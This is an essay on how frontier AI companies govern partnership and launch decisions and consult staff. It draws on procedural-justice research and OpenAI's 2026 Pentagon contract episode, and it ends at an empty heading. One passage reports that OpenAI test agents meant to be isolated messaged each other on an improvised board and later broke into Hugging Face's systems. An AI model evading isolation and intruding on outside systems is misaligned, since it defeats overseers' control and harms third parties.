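# How frontier AI companies handle staff objections to partnerships and product decisions

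## Who decides at a frontier AI company, and how staff can object

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. Their researchers often object to decisions such as selling models to armed forces, taking money from a particular investor, launching a product they think is not ready, or building the next model too fast. Most of these decisions are lawful and belong to management. Staff have no vote, but they have more influence than employees in most industries, and a company that ignores their objections may lose people it cannot easily replace.

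### Chief executives, safety bodies and boards

Anthropic's governance page *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a corporation's board of directors ordinarily selects and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages the staff. The chief executive or a lower-ranking executive usually decides on customer contracts and product launches, but the board must approve the sale of new shares to an investor. OpenAI and Anthropic have also added safety bodies, which are far more involved in launches than in contracts.

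OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's published policy for managing severe risks from its models. Under this policy, the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision on whether to deploy a model and accepts any remaining risk. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision afterwards.

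The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Fortune (2025) described the SSC as a four-person panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with authority to halt a release it finds unsafe. Kolter later testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, welcomed that testimony but pointed out that everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the overseers were largely overseeing themselves. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He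 joins the SSC but is only an observer on the company's board. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would update it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, to approve the company's periodic Risk Reports. These two executives also make the final decisions on the development and deployment plans that follow from the reports, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. However, the board and the Trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other developers already create.

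The Trust consists of five people with no financial stake in the company. They can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and would have to work through the directors they elect. The trustees also do not set strategy or run the business, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

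Anthropic's employees also receive a special class of share that carries votes on a few matters. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, worked out that these votes depend almost entirely on how many shares an employee has pledged to charity, and that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. These shares give employees formal power over how the company governs itself, but a customer contract would not ordinarily come before shareholders.

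A partnership therefore goes through fewer checks than a model does. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, but only for consistency with the Responsible Scaling Policy. Not For Private Gain complains that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its Safety and Security Committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon, because OpenAI has never published what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. Google DeepMind has no separate shareholders or trust. Its contracts and launches fall under the authority of Google's executives and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

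### Four degrees of involvement

Staff can take part in a decision to very different degrees, and two sides arguing about "consultation" misunderstand each other when they have different degrees in mind. In a hypothetical case, a frontier AI company is negotiating a two-year, $80 million contract to supply its model to a national border agency, which wants help sorting tips from the public. The chief executive hopes to sign on 30 June.

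| Degree | What happens | What staff can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Being told | The chief executive announces the signed contract on 1 July and takes questions | Nothing in this contract |
| Being consulted | The chief executive circulates the main terms on 1 June, takes written views until 14 June, then decides and gives reasons | The terms or the decision, if the views persuade the chief executive |
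| Having to agree | The contract needs the approval of an elected staff panel as well as the chief executive's | The panel can block the contract but cannot sign it |
| Deciding | Staff vote on whether to sign and on what terms, and the chief executive carries out the result | Everything |

The companies already use several of these degrees, mostly for safety documents. OpenAI informs staff by letting them request a summary of a model's test results and of the SAG's recommendation. Anthropic consults staff by committing to seek "comprehensive internal feedback" on its Risk Reports and send it to the people who approve them. The Trust and the board have to agree in the special case described above. Neither company's safety policy gives staff a collective veto over anything.

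Consultation means asking staff for their views while the decision can still change, without giving them a vote. It is performative if the decision has already been made, or if the person asking does not intend to consider the answers. Suppose the chief executive had promised the border agency in May to sign, then circulated the terms to staff in June. Staff would find it hard to tell this from real consultation, because they would see the same email and the same deadline in both cases. The outcome would not show them which it was, because a chief executive can read three hundred objections with an open mind and still sign.

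### Disagreement, danger and misconduct

Three employees object to the border contract. An engineer thinks the company should not work for border agencies at all. A researcher tested the model on similar tips and found that it sometimes invents names, which could send officers to the wrong address. An account manager saw a colleague delete those test results from the file before sending it to the agency.

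The engineer has a policy disagreement, which is an objection to a decision that is lawful and breaks no company rule. The researcher has a safety concern. The account manager has evidence of misconduct, and reporting it to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the company, is whistleblowing.

Formal channels suit the account manager best. Under the RSP, Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach, anonymously if they like, to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board on such reports every quarter. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations of the framework or how the company implements it. But both channels are for breaches of rules on the most severe risks. Deleting a border agency's test results might be fraud without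 breaching the RSP, in which case the account manager needs the company's general misconduct channel.

The researcher's position is less certain. Anthropic limits the RSP to catastrophic risks and addresses other harms through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. A model that invents names in tips endangers the people it names, but not on a catastrophic scale. At OpenAI, the researcher might have more success with the board's committee. Kolter said in the interview carried by Fortune that its remit extends well beyond existential dangers and includes, for example, chatbots that harm people's mental health.

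The engineer has no formal channel for this objection. The contract is lawful, the RSO can find it consistent with the RSP, and no investigator could uphold a complaint that it is a bad idea. The engineer can still talk to a manager, argue on the company's internal chat, sign a letter or leave. They may also be tempted to present the objection as a safety report, because safety reports get answers. That tends to end badly for everyone. The investigator spends weeks establishing that the contract breaks no rule, and the engineer, who never thought it did, concludes that the company is not listening.

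### Voice and exit

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think an organisation is going wrong can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it by complaining, arguing or protesting, which he called voice. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes people put off leaving, which gives voice more time to work.

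Leaving and complaining affect each other. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. But when leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways. Once shippers could switch to lorries, those who would have complained loudest about the trains did so, and the railway, which could count on public money, had little reason to improve. Similarly, if an AI company's most worried safety researchers resign, it may face fewer internal objections without becoming any safer.

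### What gives staff leverage, and what limits it

Threatening to quit is an unusually strong form of pressure at frontier AI companies because a small number of people have skills that all of these companies want. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for the most sought-after researchers had driven pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that these researchers post freely on X about the AI race and their rivals. thezvi estimated that Anthropic earned over $6.6 million in a year for each of its roughly 5,300 employees, so each departure can be expensive. Anthropic listed possible failure to retain key staff among the risks it disclosed to investors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

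The effects of this leverage are harder to show. In Curi's clearest example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised it. OpenAI employees also told Curi that they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the change to what the company was seeing in its own technology, and other people close to the companies pointed to the public backlash against AI. All of these pressures were rising in 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition on pacing frontier development, and outsiders cannot separate their effects.

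Several things limit staff leverage, and the one management cites most readily is competition between companies. Anthropic argues in the introduction to its RSP that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive can similarly argue that if the company refuses the border contract, a less careful rival will sign it. Whether that is true depends on which rivals would take the contract and on what terms, and staff can reasonably ask to see the evidence.

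Most employees are also much easier to replace than the researchers in the headlines, so a recruiter or junior engineer who threatens to resign has little leverage. The researchers may become easier to replace too. One threshold in Anthropic's RSP is the point at which the company's models could substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and a company that reached it would have much less to fear from a walkout.

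Pay also ties employees to the company. Technology companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity that vests (becomes the employee's own) in stages over several years. Employees who resign or are dismissed normally forfeit the unvested part. Top researchers have negotiated favourable vesting schedules, according to Curi, so the people who already have the most leverage have less to lose financially by leaving. The company can also dismiss employees. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took this as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate; OpenAI said that the three had broken the trust it needs to keep its systems safe.

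### Deciding alone or asking first

The best argument for leaving these decisions to management is accountability. If the border contract goes wrong, the board can dismiss the chief executive, but it could not dismiss a majority of the staff. Management also has to move quickly and hold its positions. Sources told Curi that policymakers in Washington were frustrated with AI companies, which they saw as inconsistent on regulation. A person close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Confidentiality also makes it harder to involve staff, though not impossible. A customer may forbid disclosure of the terms, parts of a defence contract may be classified, and any additional reader could leak the details. Anthropic has committed to sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, but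 those reports contain its own secrets, whereas a contract also contains the customer's.

The argument for asking staff first is that they notice things executives don't, though asking them doesn't guarantee that anyone will interpret those observations correctly. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 illustrates both points. Not For Private Gain recounts that in May a team there noticed AI agents, which should have been working in isolation, exchanging messages on an improvised message board. Nobody understood what it meant. In July, agents from the company's tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Employees had therefore seen a warning sign two months earlier, and it is not publicly known whether the SSC ever heard of it. But employees close to the events also misjudged them. In late June, responders who had linked suspicious activity to the tests advised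 that stopping the tests was not required.

Consultation may also make a decision seem more legitimate to people who opposed it and must now carry it out, an effect psychologists have tested in experiments. It can catch mistakes while they are easy to fix. The researcher who tested the model has no stake in finding the deal sound, unlike an executive who has spent four months negotiating it with the border agency. Before 30 June, the company can respond to the finding about invented names by adding a clause that requires an officer to check every tip against the original. Adding it after signature would mean reopening the contract.

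Accountability is an argument against giving staff a veto or a vote, but hardly against consulting them, because the chief executive still decides and answers for the result. The objections about speed and confidentiality do apply to consultation, so the chief executive has to take them into account when choosing how many people to ask, how long to give them to reply, and how much of the contract to show them.

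## What experiments show about consultation and trust

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people accept an unwelcome decision more readily after someone has listened to them. They usually do, but in some experiments listening made things worse. The reasons for the difference matter to anyone who consults staff.

Procedural justice is how fair people think a decision-making process was, as distinct from how fair they think the result was. The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker founded the field by studying court disputes. *Voice Content* (Menke, 1990) sets out their central distinction between decision control, which is a say in the result itself, and process control, which is the chance to put evidence and arguments to whoever decides. In an early experiment that Menke describes, people compared five ways of settling a dispute. They most liked a procedure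 in which each side chose a representative to present its case and a third party then gave a binding decision. They liked bargaining least, although it left all the decision control with them. The bargaining allowed only all-or-nothing outcomes, which probably made it less appealing. People may therefore be content without a vote if they can make their case properly.

Later researchers borrowed Hirschman's word "voice" for process control. They use it more narrowly than he did, to mean that someone with power gives people a chance to state their views.

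### Why a hearing can help when it changes nothing

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) found that students considered a procedure fairer when they could give their views, even if those views could not affect the decision. They asked undergraduates to draw up class schedules and set them a target for the number to complete. One group gave its views before the experimenter set the target. A second group gave its views after learning the target, knowing that it would not change. A third had no chance to comment. The first group rated the procedure fairest, followed by the second and then the third.

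The instrumental explanation for why people value voice is that it may get them the result they want. The non-instrumental explanation is that being asked shows people that those in charge respect them and regard them as full members of the group. Lind and colleagues found that the students' sense of control accounted for some but not all of the effect of voice, so both explanations seem to be partly right.

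Menke's own experiment had a similar result. Menke had 104 undergraduates react to a simulated performance appraisal, and separately varied whether their comments could influence the result and how considerately the appraiser treated them. Influence and considerate treatment each made the procedure seem fairer, so a company that offers staff only courtesy gives up part of the benefit.

Having the chance to speak may affect how fair people think a procedure is more than speaking does. *Action or opportunity* reports an experiment with 100 undergraduates in which the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. If that holds in a company, an invitation to comment affects how fair the process seems to many people who never reply.

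*When Does Voice have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments in which letting people speak after a decision worked less well than letting them speak before it only when the leader seemed confident.

### When a hearing makes things worse

Robert Folger (1977) had boys work for a "manager" who decided, over several rounds, how to split the earnings. Some of the boys could tell the manager what split they thought fair and others could not. When the boys' share stayed low throughout, those who could speak were less satisfied than those who could not. Researchers call this the frustration effect. In a later experiment, Folger and colleagues (1979) found that having a say was more likely to lower satisfaction when people learned that someone else in their position also thought the result unfair. Staff at a technology company can learn within minutes on the internal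 chat that a colleague also thinks a decision unfair.

Raised hopes are probably part of the explanation. In *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) found that having voice makes people think they will get what they want. Asking people for their views therefore raises their hopes, and they are disappointed if nothing then changes.

Suspicion is another possible cause. Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel (2012) studied what they called pseudo voice, a form of performative consultation in which managers ask for views without intending to consider them. They invited 325 employees of a Dutch healthcare organisation to complete a survey, and 137 replied. Employees rated how much opportunity they had to give their views, how far their manager disregarded those views, how often they spoke up, and how much conflict their team had.

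Employees with more opportunity to give their views generally spoke up more, but this relationship weakened as perceived disregard rose. Those who spoke up less also reported more conflict. The researchers' conclusion that employees who perceive pseudo voice "stop talking and start fighting" is stronger than their data support. They surveyed employees only once, so the results cannot show whether disregard silenced people or whether quiet people tend to think their manager isn't listening. Few employees reported much disregard (the average was about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7), so the survey mostly shows the benefit of voice weakening and provides little evidence about workplaces where distrust is high.

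Fourteen managers also answered the survey's questions, and they reported disregarding staff views somewhat more than the staff suspected. The researchers accept that undetected pseudo voice can bring managers the same benefits as genuine voice. They expect these benefits not to last, because staff who are asked repeatedly will eventually notice that their input has no effect. This is plausible, but the researchers did not follow anyone over time to check.

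### How the result changes the effect of the process

*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) is a review covering 45 separate samples. Its main finding is that the fairness of the process affects people's reactions much more when a decision goes badly for them than when it goes well. Reactions were especially negative when an unfair process was combined with a bad result.

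Several of the studies come from real workplaces. One covered 173 salaried employees of a manufacturing plant a year into a pay freeze. An explanation of how and why management had imposed the freeze made the most difference to the employees in the greatest financial hardship on every measure, including trust in management and intention to leave. Another study had 109 middle and senior managers, in 20 existing teams, work on a strategy exercise. The researchers varied whether the leader's decision matched the members' preferences and whether the leader visibly paid attention to the members by taking notes and rephrasing their arguments. Visible attention made the process seem fairer, and members who thought it fair trusted the leader more.

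The pattern is common, but its size is unclear. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average effect because the studies measured such different things, from commitment to theft. They also list studies that did not find the pattern, and a few that found the reverse. One study of employees disciplined by a supervisor tested for 18 interactions between process and result and found five.

The result of a decision affects people's satisfaction with it more than the process does, while the process has more effect on what they think of the institution that made it. So a company that consults its staff well should not expect them to come to support a contract they opposed, but it can more reasonably hope that they will keep trusting the people who signed it.

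Greenberg (1990), a field study of factories where management temporarily cut pay by 15%, measured employee theft as well as how employees felt. Workers at one plant got a thorough and sympathetic explanation, while workers at another got a brief announcement. Theft rose less at the plant that got the full explanation. Workers had no say in the cut at either plant, so explaining a decision can help even without consultation. But the study had only one plant for each kind of explanation, so other differences between the plants may have contributed to the gap in theft.

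*More Money, More Problems?* (Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham, 2017) reports a randomised experiment in an Indian garment firm, where workers were more likely to quit after a pay rise that was smaller than they had expected. Just after the rise, the researchers surveyed a random group of workers about job conditions, their supervisor and their satisfaction at work. Among those surveyed, the disappointing rise had almost no effect on quitting. This is some of the best evidence that giving workers a chance to express their views can make them less likely to leave, because the workers risked real income and the researchers counted departures instead of asking about intentions.

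A fair process can also make people think worse of themselves when they lose. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues found in *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations* that the outcome has a bigger effect on how people judge themselves when the process is fair. A researcher whose objection fails after a full hearing can't blame the process, as they could if it had been unfair, and may need to hear that the company valued the work behind the objection.

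### Why employees stay silent

All of this assumes that people use the chance to speak. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 85% recalled at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Their most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. A quarter said they thought speaking up would make no difference.

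In a meta-analysis, Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan (2021) found that speaking up and staying silent are not simply opposites. How much people speak up depends more on whether they think it will have an effect, while how much they hold back depends more on whether they feel safe. The same employee may therefore offer plenty of suggestions about a product but stay silent about a concern they are afraid to raise.

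An executive who promises that nobody will suffer for objecting may therefore still have staff who think objecting is useless, and one who reads every comment carefully may still have staff who are afraid to object because the executive let a critic's career stall last year. A small number of objections is also poor evidence of agreement. In the hypothetical border-agency case, twelve critical replies from a staff of two thousand could mean that the rest approve of the contract, are afraid to object, or gave up after the last consultation.

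### What reconciles the findings

The experiments conflict most sharply over voice that changes nothing. It helped Lind's students and the Indian garment workers, and it hurt Folger's boys.

One likely reason is honesty about what the hearing could change. The students who spoke after the decision knew that the target was fixed, so nobody had misled them. The garment workers answered a general survey that did not present the pay rise as open to change. Folger's boys, by contrast, repeatedly told the manager, who could have changed the split in the next round, what a fair one would be. If the chief executive has already promised the border agency to sign, telling staff so and asking them how to carry out the contract is safer than asking whether to sign it.

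Repetition matters too. The students and the garment workers were each heard once, while the boys got the same low share every time. Staff can hardly tell from one consultation whether the chief executive considered their views, but after five they have a record to judge by. That record can mislead them, because a chief executive who rejected five sets of objections for good reasons looks much like one who never read them.

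The two cases differ in whether people are given reasons, and the pay studies suggest that reasons also make an unwelcome decision easier to accept. The reasons have to address what people wrote. If a researcher warns that the model invents names and the company replies that it takes safety seriously, the researcher cannot tell whether anyone read the warning. A reply that officers will check every name against the original tip shows that someone did. According to *Feeling heard*, people need to believe that decision-makers take their views into account, which does not require believing that those views changed the decision.

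No single experiment varied honesty, repetition and reasons together, so this reconciliation is an inference from comparing studies that differed in many other ways.

### How far this applies to AI researchers

None of these studies took place at a frontier AI company, and many of the laboratory participants were students with little at stake. Much of the field evidence consists of employees' own ratings, and someone who likes their manager may give high marks for both listening and fairness. The workplace studies involve higher stakes, such as lost pay and jobs, but these are mostly losses to the employees themselves, whereas a researcher who objects to a military contract or a hasty launch is usually worried about other people.

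That difference may be decisive. Cropanzano et al. (2001) distinguish three reasons why people care about fairness at work: it affects what they get, it signals their standing in the group, and they hold moral principles about how people should be treated. The experiments on voice mostly concern the first two.

Research on moral conviction gives less reason to expect that a hearing will help. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen (2002) surveyed Americans about Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy whose Miami relatives wanted to keep him in the United States while his father wanted him back. They questioned people before and after federal agents seized the boy, and again after his return to Cuba. People with strong moral convictions about the case judged the fairness of the outcome mainly by whether it matched those convictions. How fair they had considered the procedure beforehand made little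 difference.

The two bodies of research therefore support different conclusions about staff who believe that a decision could lead to catastrophe. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's pattern suggests that process matters most to these staff, since they see the result as about as bad as it could be, while Skitka and Mullen's suggests that it hardly matters to them. Skitka and Mullen's pattern seems more likely to fit an engineer who thinks the company should never work for border agencies than a researcher who objects because of a test result, since the researcher could change their mind if someone fixed the fault or showed that the test was wrong.

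This research is also limited as a guide because nearly all of it measures how people react to decisions, not whether the decisions were good. In most companies, it is plainly good if staff accept a pay freeze more calmly. But if a frontier AI company is about to release a dangerous model, a consultation that leads its safety researchers to accept the release does harm. Researchers who think a model is dangerous therefore have good reason to care more about whether anyone reran the tests than about how the meeting felt.

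## Consulting staff about a partnership and answering their objections

In late February 2026, OpenAI negotiated an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It announced the agreement on a Friday and was rewriting it by the following Monday, amid objections from staff and users. A company that wants to consult staff about a partnership has to decide when to tell them, whom to ask, how much of a confidential contract to show, which terms to leave open and how to answer objections afterwards. OpenAI made all of these choices in about a week, while reporters covered nearly every step.

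The agreement grew out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic signed a contract in 2025, worth up to $200 million, that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for autonomous weapons that kill without a human decision. The Pentagon later asked for a new contract allowing all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of defence contracts.

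### OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, day by day

According to thezvi, OpenAI's negotiation began on Wednesday 25 February. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman approached Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael a day after Anthropic received its ultimatum. The two sides had a framework within 24 hours.

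On Thursday evening, Altman wrote to staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's "red lines" against mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, and that he hoped to reach a deal for classified work that respected them. He planned to meet the safety teams on Friday "before we decide what to do", and promised an all-hands meeting and office hours. The Wall Street Journal first reported on the memo, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Staff knew a day ahead that the company was looking for a deal. But if the Times' dates are right, the framework existed at about the time Altman was writing, and it is unclear whether the safety teams changed it.

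OpenAI held the all-hands on Friday afternoon, just after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Goldman (2026) drew on a source at the meeting and a written summary for *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*. Altman told staff that a potential agreement was emerging. Under it, the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", meaning the layers of technical, policy and human controls around a model, and would not force the model to do a task it refused. The models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. Staff also heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest issue for the leadership. Altman announced the deal on X a few hours later.

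This was closer to informing staff than consulting them. They heard the main terms before the public did, but had no time to study the wording or ask a lawyer about it.

On Saturday OpenAI published some of the agreement's clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new informal name. The Pentagon could use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics saw a gap, because US agencies can lawfully buy location records and other personal data from brokers, and AI can combine them into detailed profiles. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said this could amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*).

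Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Altman and his colleagues took questions on X that weekend. Altman admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed". Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the company could not protect against an agency buying commercial datasets, although the contract did prohibit mass domestic surveillance. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly dismissed the extra restrictions as "window dressing".

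On Monday 2 March, the research scientist Aidan McLaughlin posted that he did not think OpenAI's Pentagon deal "was worth it". Altman told staff the same day, in a message he later shared on X, that the company should not have rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He also announced new terms that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement. Gold reports in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that Jasmine Wang, who works on safety at OpenAI, wanted independent legal counsel to analyse the new wording.

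At another all-hands on Tuesday, Altman again called the rush a mistake. He also told staff that they might think one military operation good and another bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a source quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn't 'get to make operational decisions'*. In the fuller account in NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, Altman was describing the Pentagon's position rather than telling staff to keep quiet. He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise on the technology but did not want the company's opinion of particular military actions. Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took much the same view, writing in a company statement that operational decisions belong to the military and not to any private company.

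Some staff defended the agreement. Noam Brown, a leading researcher at OpenAI, thought the original wording left too much open and publicly backed the revised terms, but he still wanted democratic rules in place before intelligence agencies got access. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety there, gave a more reluctant defence in *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend* (2026). He would have preferred that someone else do military work, but thought the contract made it possible, though not certain, that the work would be done safely. Gold also found employees annoyed that outsiders were calling Anthropic heroic when it had itself worked with the Pentagon for years.

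### Whether staff objections changed the contract

Altman asked Michael to rework the contract after a "widespread backlash", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The backlash came from inside and outside the company at the same time. Before the deal, 96 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter about military uses of AI, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo* reported. After it, users organised a boycott, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. TechRadar's *'It just looked opportunistic and sloppy'* reported a 295% rise in ChatGPT uninstalls. We therefore cannot tell from the order of events whether employees or users led the company to act.

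A comparison of the demands with what happened by 4 March tells us a little more.

| Demand | Who made it | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close the gap on commercially bought data | Outside lawyers and critics; Brown had similar concerns | New clause announced on 2 March |
| Keep intelligence agencies out | Outside critics; Brown wanted democratic rules first | Pentagon affirmed this on 2 March |
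| Remove or narrow "all lawful purposes" | Gao and outside critics | The phrase stayed, with new limits on surveillance added |
| Strengthen the limits on autonomous weapons | Outside critics | The new language did not address them |
| Let independent lawyers read the full contract and report to staff | Staff and outside analysts | Neither Nolan nor Gold reported that OpenAI agreed |

The terms changed where staff and outsiders wanted much the same thing. Independent legal review would have served employees most directly, but there is no sign in the reporting that they got it. That would fit a company responding mainly to the public, or one that took its staff seriously but found it easier to negotiate an extra clause than access to a classified contract. The Information reported that Altman, Mulligan and Barak tried to calm employees by explaining the deal in more detail. This shows that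 the leadership cared about staff opinion, but it doesn't establish that staff opinion produced the new clause. An account from someone in the renegotiation might show whether it did.

The objections, whoever made them, quickly improved the text. On Saturday night Mulligan described commercially bought data as something OpenAI could not protect against, and by Monday evening the company had a clause about it. A few more days of consultation might have produced that clause before the announcement. They might also have failed to, because the Pentagon had reportedly insisted in its talks with Anthropic on being able to analyse such data. After the backlash, the Pentagon had its own reason to agree to the clause, since it was trying to convince the public that it did not intend to spy on Americans.

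### When to tell staff

A company that tells staff about a partnership before negotiations begin gives them the most influence, but it risks a leak or a bitter argument over a deal that never happens. If it tells them once the main terms exist, staff can object to something specific and the company can still change it. If it waits until the deal is signed, it protects the negotiation but needs the customer's consent to change the terms.

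OpenAI moved fast because it hoped to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry. thezvi believes Altman was sincere about this but considers the speed a mistake. The deadline that Friday applied to Anthropic. OpenAI's models were not yet ready for classified networks, and on the following Wednesday its national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the safeguard terms were still being negotiated. A week's delay would probably have done the military little harm. If a quick deal really would have softened the Pentagon's position, though, waiting could have lost OpenAI a chance to help Anthropic. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk within a week anyway.

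A company that expects to negotiate at short notice can consult staff in advance about the terms it would require of a type of customer. The frontier AI company in the hypothetical border-agency case could ask its staff in January what it should demand of law-enforcement customers, months before any agency calls. Staff would then have time to ask whether a ban on surveillance covers data that the customer buys. The consultation can't cover everything in a particular contract, and staff may feel cheated if the company later bends the terms they helped to write. But the company can consult them without revealing a confidential negotiation, because there is no customer yet.

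### Whom to ask and how much to show them

Asking all staff gives everyone a chance to speak and brings in people whose expertise management did not know about. But a company with thousands of employees can hardly show all of them a confidential contract. It can show more of the contract to specialists such as safety researchers and lawyers, who can also judge it better. Other staff may trust these specialists less if management chose them, which is a reason to let staff choose some of them.

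OpenAI planned to ask its safety teams about the deal and then addressed all staff at the all-hands. It published excerpts of the contract and said government rules barred it from publishing the rest because the contract was for a classified system. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that nobody could tell how strong the restrictions were without reading the whole contract, since one clause can weaken another. A commenter on a post by Barak, a staff member who defended the deal, asked whether he had read the full contract. Barak replied to other points but didn't answer that question.

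The company has several options short of publication:

- A summary is quick to write and safe to circulate, but staff have to trust whoever wrote it.
- Excerpts allow staff to check the wording, but not the clauses around it.
- A few employees, with security clearances if necessary, can read everything and tell colleagues whether the summary is accurate. They may miss legal traps.
- An independent lawyer can read everything and answer staff's questions without revealing the text. This takes time and needs the customer's permission.

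A lawyer might have been especially useful at OpenAI, because the disputes were largely about what the contract meant. OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law quoted by the same commenter, wrote that government contractors usually can't do this, although some types of agreement allow it. Someone with the full contract could have checked which type this was.

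Reading the full text would not have settled other disputes. The lawyer Brad Carson, quoted by thezvi, thought the new surveillance clause was an improvement if both sides applied it in good faith, but he showed how a hostile government lawyer might get round it. US surveillance law gives "surveillance" a narrow technical meaning, so the Pentagon could argue that analysing purchased data is not surveillance. An independent reviewer could have warned staff about this risk, but could not have told them which interpretation a court would accept.

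In the border-agency case, the chief executive could ask the agency for permission to show the draft contract to six employees and an outside lawyer. Staff would send the lawyer questions, such as whether the agency may pass tips to the police. The lawyer would answer each one with "yes", "no" or "unclear" and a sentence of explanation. If the agency refuses, the chief executive should tell staff, because a contract that no independent reader has checked deserves more caution.

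### Saying what is still open

In his Thursday memo, Altman promised to talk to the safety teams before deciding, which suggested that the whole question was open. By Friday afternoon, staff were hearing about a nearly finished agreement. He didn't say either time which terms staff could still influence and which were already settled with the Pentagon. That would have been awkward to write in the middle of a negotiation, but staff who aren't told will probably assume that they can influence all the terms or none of them.

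Altman was clearer on 3 March, when he told staff that military operations were not open for discussion. The experiments on voice suggest that people tolerate a closed decision better when they know it is closed. But the company could still decide how to build its safety stack and which models to deploy, and it could in principle refuse to renew or extend the contract. LaRossa spoke of a three-month implementation period to settle technical safeguards and specific uses. Barak wrote that Altman had promised to deploy gradually, starting with the least risky and most familiar work, and that the leadership would announce publicly if intelligence agencies became customers. The staff who understood the models best could contribute a lot to these decisions, and a list of the open ones would have given the objectors something useful to do.

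In the 1 June note on the border contract, the chief executive could tell staff that the agency's choice of which tips to investigate is permanently closed to discussion. The decision to sign, the check by an officer and the right to audit errors are open to discussion until 14 June. If the price is already fixed, the chief executive should tell staff that too.

### Answering the objections

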